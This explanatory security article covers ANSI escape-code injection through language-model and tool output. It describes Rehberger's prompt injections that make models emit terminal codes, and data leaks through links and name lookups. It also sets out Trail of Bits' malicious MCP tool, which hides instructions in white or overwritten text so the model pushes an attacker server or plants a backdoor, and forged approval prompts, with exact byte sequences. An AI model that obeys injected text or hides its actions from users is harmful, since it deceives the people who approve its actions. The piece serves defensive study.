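# ANSI escape-code injection: how language-model and tool output can hijack or deceive a terminal

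## How can printed text control a terminal, and what does a language model add?

ANSI escape-code injection is an attack on people who work at a command line. The attacker gets control codes into text that some program will print, and the terminal emulator (the program that shows a command line's text) executes those codes instead of displaying them. Depending on the codes and the terminal, they can change the text's colour, hide a line, show a false prompt, replace the clipboard's contents or, in the worst cases, run a command on the user's machine. "ANSI" refers to X3.64, the American standard that originally defined the codes. The attack is decades old, but it matters again because language models now write into terminals, and the tools they call bring in text from strangers.

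### One stream for text and commands

The weakness comes from the design of early terminals, which were physical devices with a screen and keyboard on a cable, such as the VT100 that Digital Equipment Corporation introduced in 1978. The computer sent text down the cable, and commands to move the cursor or clear the screen had to travel the same way. Terminal emulators imitate those devices in software and still receive text and commands together. According to *Control Sequences*, part of the documentation for the current terminal emulator Ghostty, programs can communicate with the terminal only by writing bytes to it, and a special syntax separates commands from text. That syntax doesn't record who wrote a byte, so when a user prints a file with `cat`, the Unix command that copies a file to the screen, the terminal receives the same kind of stream whether the user, a colleague or an attacker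 wrote the file.

A program that prints the word "done" in green might contain the string `\x1b[32mdone\x1b[0m` in its source code. The terminal receives thirteen bytes and displays only the four that spell "done".

| Bytes (hexadecimal) | Characters | What the terminal does |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | ESC | Stops displaying and starts to collect a command |
| 5B | [ | Treats the command as one with numeric parameters |
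| 33 32 | 32 | Stores the parameter 32, which stands for green text |
| 6D | m | Ends the command and applies the colour |
| 64 6F 6E 65 | done | Displays four letters in green |
| 1B 5B 30 6D | ESC [0m | Resets the text to its normal appearance |

Everything from ESC to "m" is an escape sequence. Its digits and final letter are ordinary characters that the terminal would display anywhere else. *XTerm Control Sequences* (Moy, Gildea and Dickey), the reference for the terminal emulator xterm, explains that processing is modal. Once a sequence has begun, the terminal keeps collecting characters until the sequence is complete or a byte arrives that the syntax forbids. If a filter deletes only the ESC bytes, the user sees `[32mdone[0m`, which is ugly but harmless.

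ESC is character 27 and has no visible shape, so people write it in various ways. David Leadbeater's 2023 conference talk *Terminally Owned* lists `\033`, `\x1b` and the JSON form `\u001b` among others, along with `^[`, the caret notation that `cat -v` prints. These spellings are harmless until a program decodes them into the real byte. *Weaponizing Plain Text*, a slide deck from the same year by the security researcher STÖK, shows a web server returning an attacker's text inside a JSON error message. A JSON decoder produces a real ESC byte if there is one backslash before `u001b`, but only the visible spelling if there are two.

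Two families of sequence matter most here. CSI sequences begin with ESC [ and take only numbers. They set colours, move the cursor to any row and column, and erase a line or the whole screen. Text attribute 8 makes characters invisible on terminals that support it. OSC sequences begin with ESC ] and carry a string, which ends at a bell character or at ESC followed by a backslash. They can affect more than the text area. OSC 2 sets the window title, and OSC 8 makes a clickable link whose visible text need not match its real address. OSC 52 writes to the clipboard, but if a question mark replaces the data, the sequence is a request for the clipboard's contents. Leadbeater reports in the full write-up on dgl.cx that few emulators other than xterm support reading the clipboard this way, and several Linux distributions ship xterm with it switched off.

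Some control codes don't need ESC. A bell character makes the terminal beep. A carriage return sends the cursor to the start of the line, and a backspace moves it one place left, so the next text overwrites what was there. Leadbeater used this to build a one-line script consisting of a command to print "evil", a comment sign, six backspaces and the word "good". When displayed with `cat`, the script appears to print "good", but when the shell (the program that runs typed commands) runs it, it prints "evil". Other single characters stand for a whole ESC pair. Hexadecimal 9B, for example, is equivalent to ESC [. Leadbeater writes on dgl.cx that Kitty, WezTerm and the terminals built on the VTE library accept such characters by default. A filter that searches only for ESC misses these characters.

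### Thirty years of hostile text

*Wall and talkd pass binary data* (Quinn, 1994), a post to the Bugtraq security mailing list, included a small program called flash, which the hacker magazine Phrack printed that September. The program abused "talk", a chat service that could write to another user's terminal uninvited. Its codes reset the victim's terminal, switched the character set to line-drawing symbols and set the screen flashing. These effects were disruptive, but Quinn had heard of a more dangerous feature in some terminals, which would store a string and then re-issue it as though the user had typed it. He searched for such a sequence in xterm and did not find one.

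HD Moore's *Terminal Emulator Security Issues* (Digital Defense, 2003) describes an attack that combines two xterm features. One escape sequence sets the window title, and another makes the terminal report the title back, which places it on the command line. An attacker could therefore set a command as the title, request the report, make the text invisible and print a message asking the victim to press Enter. The victim had to press the key because most emulators would not accept a carriage return inside a title. Moore wrote that the idea of attacking a terminal with hostile input had already been around for more than ten years.

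Much of this still worked twenty years later. G-Research's *The Terminal Escapes* (2023) summarises an audit in which Leadbeater, then at that firm, found ten CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities) that might let an attacker run commands, though the list at the end of the longer write-up has twelve entries. Moore's command from 2003 ran unmodified against WezTerm. In ConEmu, a Windows emulator, the window title could contain control characters, so the attack no longer needed the victim to press anything. xterm's developers had fixed another flaw in 2008 but left the faulty behaviour in their documentation, and the developers of several other emulators copied it from there. Leadbeater also showed that, in the default configuration of Git for Windows, viewing a project's history with `git log` was enough to run an attacker's command if a commit message contained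 the codes.

STÖK's slides describe an attack through log files, which is closer to the situation with language models. An attacker requests a web address that contains encoded escape sequences. The server cannot find the page and writes the request to its error log. When an administrator later prints the log with `cat`, `tail` or `grep`, the terminal executes the codes, which may clear the screen every time the log is displayed or copy a command to the clipboard. The attacker needs no access to the administrator's machine, because a trusted program stores the text and a trusted person prints it. Opening the log in vim is safer, since vim shows the ESC byte in caret notation.

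### Working features and broken ones

These cases involve two kinds of harm that need different remedies. In the first, the terminal works as its designers intended, and the harm comes from who controls the text it displays. Examples include invisible text, a moved cursor and a misleading link. Leadbeater found another example, a leak in Apple's Terminal. A sequence for tracking the working directory can name a remote machine, and the terminal looks that name up on the network, which tells whoever runs the name server that somebody has displayed the text. No terminal update can remove this kind of harm without also removing a feature that honest programs use.

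The other kind is a bug in the emulator that lets displayed text execute code, and a patch fixes it. The classification can change over time. Title reporting was a documented feature in 2003, but by 2023 nearly all emulators disabled it by default, and the remaining cases were treated as vulnerabilities.

A flaw in iTerm2, a terminal emulator for macOS, shows how far the second kind can go. *"cat readme.txt" is not safe in iTerm2* (Hung Nguyen, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex found it. To provide extra features when a user logs in to a remote machine over SSH, the standard protocol for remote sessions, iTerm2 sends that machine a small script called the conductor. iTerm2 and the conductor then exchange messages as escape sequences inside the ordinary text stream. iTerm2 did not check that the messages it received came from a real conductor, so a text file could supply the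 conductor's messages, written in advance.

When the victim printed such a file, its opening sequence signaled the presence of a conductor. iTerm2 sent its usual queries, first for the remote machine's shell and then for its Python version, and the file contained a reply to each. iTerm2 then built a command for the conductor, using an argument that the attacker had placed in the opening sequence. It encoded the command in base64, which uses letters, digits, plus signs and slashes, and wrote it out to be sent over SSH. But no SSH session existed, so the user's own shell received the encoded text as if it had been typed. Most of the text was not a valid command and failed, but the attacker had chosen the argument so that the last piece formed a valid file path, and the shell ran the file at that path if it was executable.

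The attack works only if the working folder already contains the malicious file, as noted in NVD's *CVE-2026-41253 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database. A downloaded archive can meet this condition by delivering the text and the program together, as it did in the finders' demonstration. They reported the flaw on 30 March 2026 and iTerm2's source code had a fix the next day, but Nguyen published on 17 April, before any stable release included it. Version 3.6.10, built three days later, appears to be the first that does, according to VPNCentral's *iTerm2 flaw turns terminal text into code execution through SSH integration*. The finders also prompted a model to rebuild a working exploit from the patch alone, so the public fix already contained most of what attackers needed.

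### What the model adds

A command-line agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, uses a language model in a terminal. The agent sends the user's request to the model, which replies with text for the user or a request to read a file or run a command. The agent carries out any such request and returns the result to the model. Before a risky step, the agent usually shows an approval prompt, which lets the user refuse.

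Many agents also connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as one for searching a company's documents. It sends the agent a list of its tools, each described in ordinary language, and the agent passes these descriptions to the model so that it can choose a tool. When the model calls a tool, the server returns the output. These messages are in JSON, which does not allow a raw ESC byte inside a string but does allow `\u001b`. The agent's JSON decoder routinely converts `\u001b` into a raw ESC byte.

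The model has a weakness much like the terminal's. It receives the user's request, web pages and tool output as one run of text, and it can't reliably separate instructions from material it should only read. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants an instruction in a page, file or email, and a model that reads it may follow it as if the user had written it. An agent running in a terminal therefore combines two systems that can treat data as commands.

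In April 2026, following a suggestion from Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA, MITRE added material on language models to *CWE-150*, the entry for this weakness in its widely used catalogue of software flaws. In the entry's example, an attacker slips text into a model's training data, causing the model's answers to contain escape codes that the user's terminal acts on. Prompt injection is easier because the attacker only has to place text in something the model will read.

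Escape codes can reach the screen by two routes. In the first, the model writes an escape sequence into its answer, because the user asked for coloured text or because injected text told it to, and the application prints the answer unfiltered. Johann Rehberger demonstrated this in December 2024 under the name Terminal DiLLMa. In the log-file attack, the attacker's request must already contain the ESC character, because the log only repeats the attacker's bytes. A model, however, can compose the sequence from a description in plain English, in which case a filter that searches incoming web pages for control characters would find nothing to remove.

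The other route is tool output, including the descriptions that an MCP server sends. The model need not produce any codes, because the agent passes the server's text, codes included, to both the model and the screen. The security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated such an attack in April 2025. Unless the agent filters the text, the model receives every byte, while the user sees only what remains after the terminal has executed the codes. For example, a person who prints Leadbeater's script sees "good" and no sign of the hidden text, while a model that reads the same file gets "evil", the six backspaces and "good".

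## What can an attacker do through a model's own output, and how readily do models emit the codes?

On 25 November 2024, Leon Derczynski, who created the open-source scanner garak, reported that language models can emit the ESC byte itself, not just visible spellings of it such as `\x1b`. Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, built on the finding eleven days later in a post titled *Terminal DiLLMa*. Rehberger already had notes on the terminal tricks that Leadbeater and STÖK had described, and turned them into tests for prompt injection.

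### From a hostile file to the screen

For the first test, Rehberger wrote a small command-line program in Python. The user gives it a system prompt (standing instructions for the model) and a file to analyse. The program sends both to a November 2024 preview version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and prints the reply.

In the demonstration, the user asks for a summary of an attacker's file that contains instructions for the model. The model follows those instructions and puts escape sequences in its reply. The program prints the reply unchanged, so the terminal beeps and shows coloured, flashing text. Rehberger then extended the program into dillma.py, an app for testing attacks and defences, and used it to summarise a hostile web page. This time the codes also moved the cursor and cleared the screen.

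The user did nothing unusual, and the terminal worked as designed. The model followed the injected instructions, but the damage depended on the program's developer, who chose to print the model's output without treating it as untrusted. Rehberger expects the same problem in any command-line tool that prints replies this way, and possibly in tools that use a model to read or write log files, where the result would resemble STÖK's attack.

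Rehberger describes three ways to get the codes into a reply:

- **Native generation.** The attacker describes the codes in words, and the model composes them itself. This worked well, though a demonstration sometimes took a couple of tries.
- **Reflection.** The attacker puts real control characters in the file and asks the model to repeat them. Rehberger discovered only late in the testing that models can read these characters, and found this method much more reliable.
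- **Code execution.** Some applications let the model write and run short programs. A program can produce character 27 exactly, however badly the model itself handles unusual characters.

The idea of using code execution came from Rehberger's earlier work on invisible Unicode characters. Google's Gemini could not reliably emit those characters by itself, but it could when it wrote a program to print them.

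A filter on incoming text could catch reflection but neither of the other methods, because only reflection needs control characters in the attacker's file.

### What the injected codes can do

Many of the screen effects are only a nuisance, but Rehberger's tests also include some that could deceive the user, such as hidden text in the reply and backspaces that remove words already printed. Another test opens a clickable link and never closes it, so everything in the terminal becomes part of the link.

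Links can also leak data. An attacker can inject an instruction for the model to copy something from its context into a web address and wrap that address in an OSC 8 link. The context is the text the model is working from, including the user's request, the files it has read and the system prompt. If the user opens the link, the browser sends the address, and the data in it, to the attacker's server. Apple's Terminal did not support these clickable links when Rehberger tested it. The terminal inside VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, displayed them but required the user to confirm before it opened the address.

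The same leak is well known in web chat applications. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) lists eleven products, including ChatGPT and Bing Chat, in which an injected instruction could make the application load an image from an address containing the user's data. The terminal version is weaker because an image loads automatically, whereas the terminal link needs a click and, in VS Code, a confirmation. A leak that needs a click can still be serious. In July 2024, Microsoft fixed such a leak in its 365 Copilot assistant, where an email could make the assistant fetch material from the user's inbox and hide it in a link as invisible characters.

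Apple's Terminal had a worse problem, because the network lookup that Leadbeater had found could leak data without a click. With an ordinary text file, the attacker has to write the machine name in advance, so the lookup reveals little more than that somebody displayed the file. A model makes the attack stronger because it can write a new name for each reply and include words from the user's context, which the lookup then sends to the attacker's name server. Embrace The Red demonstrated this with Gemini, using code execution to produce the sequence, and the behaviour that Leadbeater had reported in 2023 still worked.

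Rehberger also used OSC 52 to replace the contents of the clipboard, which has no effect until the user pastes. If the planted text is a command followed by a newline, the shell can treat the newline as the Enter key and run the command immediately. Most terminals Rehberger tested removed the final newline, which leaves the command on the line where the user has a chance to notice it. Some kept the newline, so the attack could run code in them.

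These demonstrations show that the whole chain can work with the models of late 2024, but Rehberger gives no success rates. He also noticed that the preview version of GPT-4o seemed more susceptible to very simple injections than the standard version, so the choice of model may have helped the attacks succeed.

### When the terminal also lets text read the clipboard

Writing to the clipboard lets an attacker change what the user pastes, and reading from it can expose a password. Few terminals allow this, but Warp, a terminal emulator with built-in support for AI agents, did. Pelaseyed (2026) explains in *When Terminal Output Owns Your Clipboard* that versions from April 2021 until a fix in May 2026 obeyed both the read and write forms of OSC 52 in any text they displayed. Warp did not ask the user first and had no setting that blocked the sequences by default.

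An attacker could use the form that writes to the clipboard to swap a command, web address or cryptocurrency wallet address after the user copies it and before they paste it. When Warp received the form that reads the clipboard, it sent the contents to the program running in the terminal as though the user had typed them. Those contents might be a one-time login code or an access token.

*CVE-2026-48725* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 8.1 out of 10. It rates the impact on confidentiality and data integrity as high, and lists no impact on availability. The attacker needs no account on the user's machine, but the user has to display the attacker's text.

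How easily an attacker can get the clipboard's contents depends on where Warp sends its answer. If the user has logged in to a hostile machine over SSH, the answer goes straight to that machine. If a local agent has printed a model's reply, the answer goes to the agent or the shell on the user's own computer, and the attacker needs another step to get it, perhaps a second injected instruction that makes the agent pass the text on. Pelaseyed writes that viewing the attacker's output is the only precondition, which seems right for the hostile machine but too simple for a web page that a model has summarised. The researchers confirmed the flaw by displaying crafted text in the real macOS application, but did not run a complete attack through a model. Pelaseyed points out that models, tools and web pages can now all supply text to an agent's terminal.

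Removing OSC 52 would have inconvenienced honest users, so Warp kept it and added a setting that denies clipboard access by default. The sequence is commonly used to copy text to one's own clipboard while logged in to a remote machine, as jvns.ca's *Standards for ANSI escape codes* (2025) mentions. The editor vim and the terminal manager tmux also use it.

A related flaw affected Warp until the same release. According to *CVE-2026-48720* (2026), an entry in the OSV vulnerability database, Warp accepted an escape sequence that carried a whole file and saved the file to disk without asking. Text from a remote machine could overwrite files on the user's computer. The flaw's severity score is 8.8, slightly higher than the clipboard flaw's.

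### Testing models with garak

To find out how readily models emit the codes, somebody has to ask many models in the same way and count the replies. Derczynski's scanner, garak, does this. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* explains that the tool sends prompts designed to make a model fail, in sets called probes, and that programs called detectors then check each reply for the failure. Its ansiescape module has three probes, which garak's reference documentation describes:

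- **AnsiEscaped** tries to make the model write spelled-out codes, such as `\x1b[`.
- **AnsiRaw** tries to make the model emit the real control bytes.
- **AnsiRawTokenizerHF** inspects the model's vocabulary and does not ask the model anything.

Tests of this sort make a direct request to the model. In one example from the security company Mindgard, the tester asks the model to repeat exactly a string that contains the spelled-out code for blinking text. To test for real control bytes, Mindgard makes the same request with the bytes themselves in the string. PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit for testing AI systems by attacking them, can also ask a model about the codes or ask it to convert a spelled-out code into real characters.

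The distinction between AnsiEscaped and AnsiRaw matters because a terminal does not execute spelled-out codes. Model providers usually send replies as JSON, but decoding the JSON only restores what the model wrote. A spelled-out code stays spelled out unless something decodes it again, as might happen when a user pastes it into a `printf` command or an agent runs a script that contains it.

Agents run scripts that models write, so the second decoding is a realistic concern. But a model that couldn't write `\x1b[32m` couldn't help a programmer print green text. Failing AnsiEscaped is therefore much weaker evidence of danger than failing AnsiRaw, and garak accordingly puts AnsiRaw in tier 1 and AnsiEscaped in tier 3.

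The vocabulary check needs a little explanation. Models read and write text in pieces called tokens, which come from a fixed list. If the list contains a token that includes a complete ESC [ pair, the model can begin an escape sequence in a single step. The probe collects all such risky tokens and adds one harmless token. Each risky token counts as a failure and the harmless one as a pass, so the score is

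score = 1 / (number of risky tokens + 1)

A model with one risky token scores 0.5, and a model with four scores 0.2. A model with none scores 1, because the harmless token keeps its result from being empty.

This score measures only what the vocabulary contains, and a model with four risky tokens might never use them. A perfect score doesn't prove that the model is safe either, because many vocabularies contain a token for every byte, and a model may be able to assemble a sequence from tokens that look harmless individually. The probe is off by default and works only with models loaded through software from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, because garak needs access to the list of tokens.

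### The published results

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is a public catalogue of AI system failures. In March 2026, AVID (2026) published an AnsiRaw result for Google's gemma-3n-E4B-it and, a day later, one for Essential AI's rnj-1-instruct. A February report covers Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905. AVID also has a result for rnj-1-instruct on spelled-out codes.

These reports are easy to read backwards because the text of each one describes the number as a count of failures, but the column is headed "Passed". Kimi-K2 emitted codes in 52 of 58 replies under one reading and in only 6 under the other.

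The heading is correct. Derczynski, Anderson and Majumdar explain in *AVID Announces Integration with garak, a Vulnerability Scanner for LLMs* that garak converts its log into a report for AVID, so the numbers keep the meaning they have in garak. According to NVIDIA's guide, the first number in a garak result is how many replies "seemed to behave OK" and the second is the total number of replies. garak's documentation for the conversion, *report (AVID)*, likewise defines the score as an average pass percentage. A higher score therefore means the model emitted fewer codes.

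| Model | Codes tested | Passed | Replies that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3n-E4B-it | Real bytes | 39 of 58 (67.2%) | 19 (32.8%) |
| rnj-1-instruct | Real bytes | 46 of 58 (79.3%) | 12 (20.7%) |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 | Real bytes | 52 of 58 (89.7%) | 6 (10.3%) |
| rnj-1-instruct | Spelled out | 15 of 51 (29.4%) | 36 (70.6%) |

All three models emitted real control bytes in some replies, but none did so in most of them. With only 58 replies per model, the difference between gemma-3n and rnj-1 could easily be chance, but the gap between gemma-3n and Kimi-K2 is harder to explain that way. For rnj-1, spelled-out codes were far more common than real ones, as one would expect if the model had learned from a lot of source code. This comparison is rough because the two probes use different prompts.

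garak's *Reporting* warns that a failure rate pooled over all replies understates the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, because one success is enough. garak can therefore also calculate hit@k, the chance that at least one of k replies to the same prompt contains the failure. AVID's reports give only the pooled rate.

The tested models are also a poor guide to the best ones now in use. AVID's *Database* lists ansiescape tests of two more, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Mistral's Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501. Anyone can download these five models, and none is among the strongest of late 2026. The AVID results don't show whether newer models emit the codes less often, perhaps because their developers have trained them not to, or more often, perhaps because they follow unusual requests more accurately.

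These tests also differ from Rehberger's attack in who makes the request. In the tests, the model repeats a string because its own user asked it to, and the reply causes harm only if a program prints it raw. In an injection, the model must first follow an instruction it found in a file and then produce the right bytes. The direct requests test only the second step, so if a model usually ignores instructions in files, real attacks will succeed less often than the AnsiRaw results suggest. But an attacker can search for better wording than garak's fixed prompts, and can supply the bytes for the model to repeat. A model that passed every AnsiRaw prompt could still deliver the codes by writing a program that prints them, the method Rehberger used with Gemini.

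## How can tool output hide instructions or falsify what a user approves?

Escape codes in a tool's description or output can reach the terminal unless the agent filters them out before printing. Claude Code version 0.2.76 filtered neither, according to Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (29 April 2025).

### White text on a white background

Trail of Bits wrote a malicious MCP tool for the test. In the tool's description, the researchers presented it as a source of information about the user's network and told the model to call it before answering any question about programming, security or IT. They added that privacy and auditing rules required the call, to make the instruction sound official.

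The tool returned dull facts about the user's computers, for example that the Linux machine ran Ubuntu and the Mac had Photoshop. Among them was the statement that the Windows environment required Python downloads from a server at 192.168.1.99. The user could not see this statement because the CSI sequence before it, `\x1B[38;5;231;49m`, made the text white (`38;5;231`) and set the background to the terminal's default (`49`). The number 231 is a colour in a 256-colour palette, where colours 16 to 231 combine six levels of red, green and blue, numbered 0 to 5, by the formula 16 + 36r + 6g + b. Colour 231 has all three at 5, which makes white.

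After the hidden sentence, a shorter sequence, `\x1B[m`, restored the normal colours. The model received the hidden sentence with the rest of the text and later recommended the attacker's server for downloads. The server's address is in a range reserved for private networks, so a developer could easily mistake it for the company's own package server. Anyone who installed packages from it could build the attacker's code into their own software.

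White text is hidden only on a white background. Trail of Bits describes this as the default in most terminals, but many developers use a dark background. An attacker could also make the background white, but that would leave a conspicuous white bar on a dark screen. Text attribute 8, the code for invisible text, avoids this problem on terminals that support it. Even when the colours match, the hidden words leave a gap, and selecting it with the mouse will usually reveal them.

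The colour only kept the user from seeing the sentence and objecting. It did not help persuade the model, which might have followed the same sentence in ordinary black text. Trail of Bits reports a successful demonstration but no success rate, and the attack requires the user to have already connected the malicious server.

### Overwriting, clearing and mislabelled links

Trail of Bits also describes hiding an instruction by printing over it. In its example, the tool's output begins with an instruction to run a command that sends the attacker the user's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys. Escape codes then move the cursor back to the start of the instruction, and a harmless code scan report overwrites it.

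The example uses `\x1b[2F`, which moves the cursor up two lines, but the explanation below it gives `\x1b[1F`, which moves it up only one. The example is correct for the text as printed, because the instruction takes up three lines and the cursor is on the last. The next code, `\x1b[1G`, moves the cursor to the first column, where the F code has already put it.

Even with the right number, the covering text must be long enough to hide what is beneath it. The first line of the instruction has 43 characters and the first line of the scan report has 35, so the word "command" would remain visible at the end, and "to" would remain on the second line. An attacker could avoid this by erasing each line before writing on it.

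Window width is harder for the attacker to handle, because the cursor codes count screen rows. As one unbroken paragraph of 140 characters, the instruction would take up two rows in an 80-column window and three in a 60-column one, so the cursor would have to move up one row in the first case and two in the second. An agent that indents tool output also changes the count. The attacker usually doesn't know the width, and a wrong guess leaves part of the instruction visible or damages the text above it.

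Clearing the screen takes less precision. One code moves the cursor to the top left corner, and another erases everything from there to the bottom. Trail of Bits used this to hide a long instruction to add a backdoor to the user's software and not mention it to the user. Bland facts about servers came after the instruction. Trail of Bits suggests adding blank lines so the user thinks a long output has scrolled the window.

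The erase code in the example clears only what is on the screen. If the instruction is taller than the window, its first lines have already moved into the scrollback, the stored text that a user can scroll up to read, and they stay there. Some terminals have another code that deletes the scrollback too, but it also removes the user's earlier commands and output, which the user is likely to notice.

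A mislabelled link deceives the user without hiding any text. An attacker can use OSC 8 to display a real service's address as the link's text and send anyone who clicks it to a phishing site. The attack doesn't depend on the user's window size or colours, but as with Rehberger's links, the terminal must support OSC 8 and the user must click.

### Claude Code since the test

Trail of Bits expected other command-line agents to have similar weaknesses, and at least one other project has changed how it displays tool output. Crush, Charm's terminal coding agent, now converts escape sequences and control characters into a harmless visible form (Hoxha, *Merge pull request #176 from charmbracelet/escape-sequences*).

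Claude Code's behavior is less clear. The entries in Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) from version 2.1.75 in March to version 2.1.114 in April don't mention filtering escape codes from MCP output. One entry mentions a faster `stripAnsi`, a function that removes such codes, but doesn't specify which text it processes. Anthropic may have added a filter at another time or without announcing it, so the result from version 0.2.76 may not hold for current versions.

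Since version 2.1.81, Claude Code has collapsed MCP calls that read or search into a single line naming the server, and the user has to press Ctrl+O to see more. An attacker whose tool output is collapsed has little need to hide instructions in white text, because most users will never see the output, but the escape codes become useful again when a suspicious user expands the line.

Anthropic has fixed several related problems:

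- Version 2.1.113, in April 2026, closed a way to disguise a command whose first line was a comment. The transcript now shows the whole command.
- A release in the summer fixed tabs and invisible Unicode characters that could hide part of a command from the approval dialog, as Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.223 Major Updates* (2026) describes. These characters are not escape codes, but the user is misled in the same way.
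- In another release, Anthropic stopped control bytes in the output of background agents from reaching the terminal through the screen that lists those agents.
- In October, Anthropic (2026) made skills (reusable instructions for the agent) and custom commands refuse shell commands that contain raw control characters other than tabs and newlines. The error message shows where the characters are.

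These fixes apply to specific places where text enters or leaves the program. They suggest that Anthropic takes the problem seriously, but also that more than a year after the test, unfiltered text could still reach the screen by several paths.

Since 28 September 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions have started in auto mode unless the user or their organisation has chosen another mode. In auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions so that the user has to approve fewer of them. The classifier reads the text of a command rather than the screen, so white letters or a moved cursor should not affect its decision, although misleading wording might.

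### Prompts that misstate the request

An attacker who hides an instruction from the user still needs the model to follow it, but an attacker who can alter the approval prompt may get the user to authorise the harmful action directly.

Deno, a program for running JavaScript, had such a flaw in 2023. Deno asks the user before letting a script start another program. The first line of the prompt names that program, and the second names the function that made the request. In vulnerable versions, a script could supply part of the second line, including escape codes.

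Julia's *Interactive `run` permission prompt spoofing via improper ANSI neutralization*, an advisory on the flaw (CVE-2023-28446), includes a working example. A Deno script asks to run `cat` on the file that lists the computer's user accounts. In the second line of the permission prompt, it inserts codes that move the cursor up and erase the first line, then prints a replacement that names the harmless program `echo`. The rest of the prompt is genuine. A user who presses "y" thinks they are allowing `echo`, but Deno runs `cat`. The attacker could have chosen any other program on the machine.

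This forgery is more reliable than printing over tool output because Deno always lays out the prompt the same way, so the attacker knows how far to move the cursor. The example worked on version 1.31.1, and Deno fixed the flaw in 1.31.2.

OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had a similar weakness in 2026. An attacker could exploit a tool's title, which OpenClaw displayed in approval prompts for tools that reached it through the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to editors and other programs. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-35651 Detail* (2026), a malicious title could alter what the user saw in both the prompt and the permission log. Someone who later printed the log to check what they had approved could be deceived again.

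According to OSV's *GHSA-4hmj-39m8-jwc7* (2026), the fix cleans titles where they enter the program and extends OpenClaw's existing filter, which removed only some codes, to all CSI sequences. The entry doesn't include a forged prompt like Deno's, so it doesn't show how convincing an attack on OpenClaw could have been.

Sources differ on which version first contained the fix. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw 2026.2.13 < 2026.3.25* lists 2026.3.25, while GitLab lists 2026.3.28. OSV gives 2026.3.25 in its description and 2026.3.28 in its version data. The description also lists 2026.3.24 as the newest release at the time of checking, so 2026.3.25 was probably a guess at the next version number. All three sources list 2026.3.24 as vulnerable, and 2026.3.28 is the safer minimum version.

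### Ordinary data inside trusted displays

Claude HUD, a plugin that adds a status display to Claude Code, makes clickable links from the current folder's path and the web address of the current Git branch. VulnCheck's *Claude HUD 0.0.12 Terminal Injection via OSC 8 Hyperlinks* and Mondoo's *CVE-2026-47090* both describe how the plugin copied these values into OSC 8 sequences, the escape codes for links, without cleaning them. An attacker could therefore use a folder path or branch address to inject escape codes into the terminal.

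Unix systems allow almost any byte in a folder name, including ESC. A name containing ESC followed by a backslash would end the link's address early, and the terminal would execute any codes that came next. An attacker could use them to forge a prompt or replace the clipboard's contents. A malicious branch address could also make the user's browser contact the attacker's server, but only if the user clicked the link. The plugin's developers had to clean the values before building the link, because removing every escape code from the finished display would have removed the plugin's legitimate links too.

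GitHub's command-line tool, GitHub CLI, had two related flaws. The first affected logs from GitHub Actions, a service that runs tests and other automated jobs. An outsider may be able to influence such a log by proposing a change to a project, which can start a job automatically. According to Corgea's *GitHub CLI*, the tool printed the log's escape codes unfiltered when a maintainer viewed it. The codes could change the window title or the displayed text, and in some terminal programs, such as `screen`, they might run a command.

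That fix covered only the command for viewing logs. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64654* (2026) lists other content that the tool still printed unfiltered, including pull requests (proposed changes), releases, skills and agent tasks. Agent tasks are jobs that a user gives to a coding agent on GitHub, so their text may have been written by a model or copied from elsewhere. The ordinary command for viewing a task displays this text, even if the user is not running an agent locally.

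| Flaw | What the attacker controls | Severity (out of 10) | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, CVE-2026-35651 | Tool title | Medium, 5.3 | Version 2026.3.28 |
| Claude HUD, CVE-2026-47090 | Folder path or branch address | Low, 2.4 | Code change 234d9aa, after version 0.0.12 |
| GitHub CLI, CVE-2026-45803 | Log of an automated job | Low, 3.5 | Version 2.92.0 |
| GitHub CLI, CVE-2026-64654 | Pull requests, agent tasks and other content | Medium, 5.3 | Version 2.97.0 |

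### Why the severity scores are low

These scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which considers how easily an attacker can use a flaw and how much damage it does. The only damage counted in OpenClaw's score is a low impact on integrity, meaning the attacker can change some information. The score leaves out what happens if the user believes the forged prompt and approves a harmful command.

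OSV's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025) describes an earlier Claude Code flaw, in which a mistake in how the program interpreted commands let an attacker's command run without the approval prompt. It scored 8.7, compared with 5.3 for the OpenClaw flaw. Both have the same ratings for ease of attack, since the attacker can work remotely, needs no account and needs only limited interaction from the user. The difference in score comes entirely from the potential damage, which was rated high for confidentiality, integrity and availability in the Claude Code flaw.

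A user who approves a harmful command because of a forged prompt can suffer the same damage as one who never saw a prompt. The forgery can reasonably be scored lower because the user might refuse or notice something odd. But the gap between the two scores seems too large for a prompt meant to stop harmful commands, especially if users approve most requests out of habit.

The other scores are low partly because the attacks need particular conditions. The Claude HUD rating assumes that the attacker already has some access to the user's machine and that the user takes an active part. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64654 github.com/cli/cli* (2026) rates the GitHub CLI flaw medium, even though its title includes "allows command execution". Its description limits command execution to some terminal emulators. In others, the effects may be only cosmetic, so the score alone doesn't show how dangerous the flaw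 is in a particular user's terminal.

### Evidence of real attacks

Trail of Bits, VulnCheck, OSV and INCIBE describe what an attacker could do with these techniques and flaws, but none of them reports a victim. MITRE's *CVE-2026-35651* (2026) records that the US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the OpenClaw flaw on 14 April 2026 and entered "none" under exploitation. That assessment covers only this one flaw, and CISA made it just four days after the US vulnerability database published the flaw.

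The lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has used these methods. A successful attack may leave nothing unusual on the screen, and a victim who installs a malicious package may never connect the package with an invisible sentence in a tool's output. To find the cause, an investigator would need to view the original bytes, perhaps from the agent's saved transcript, in a program that displays escape codes without executing them.

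## Which defences work, and where do they fail?

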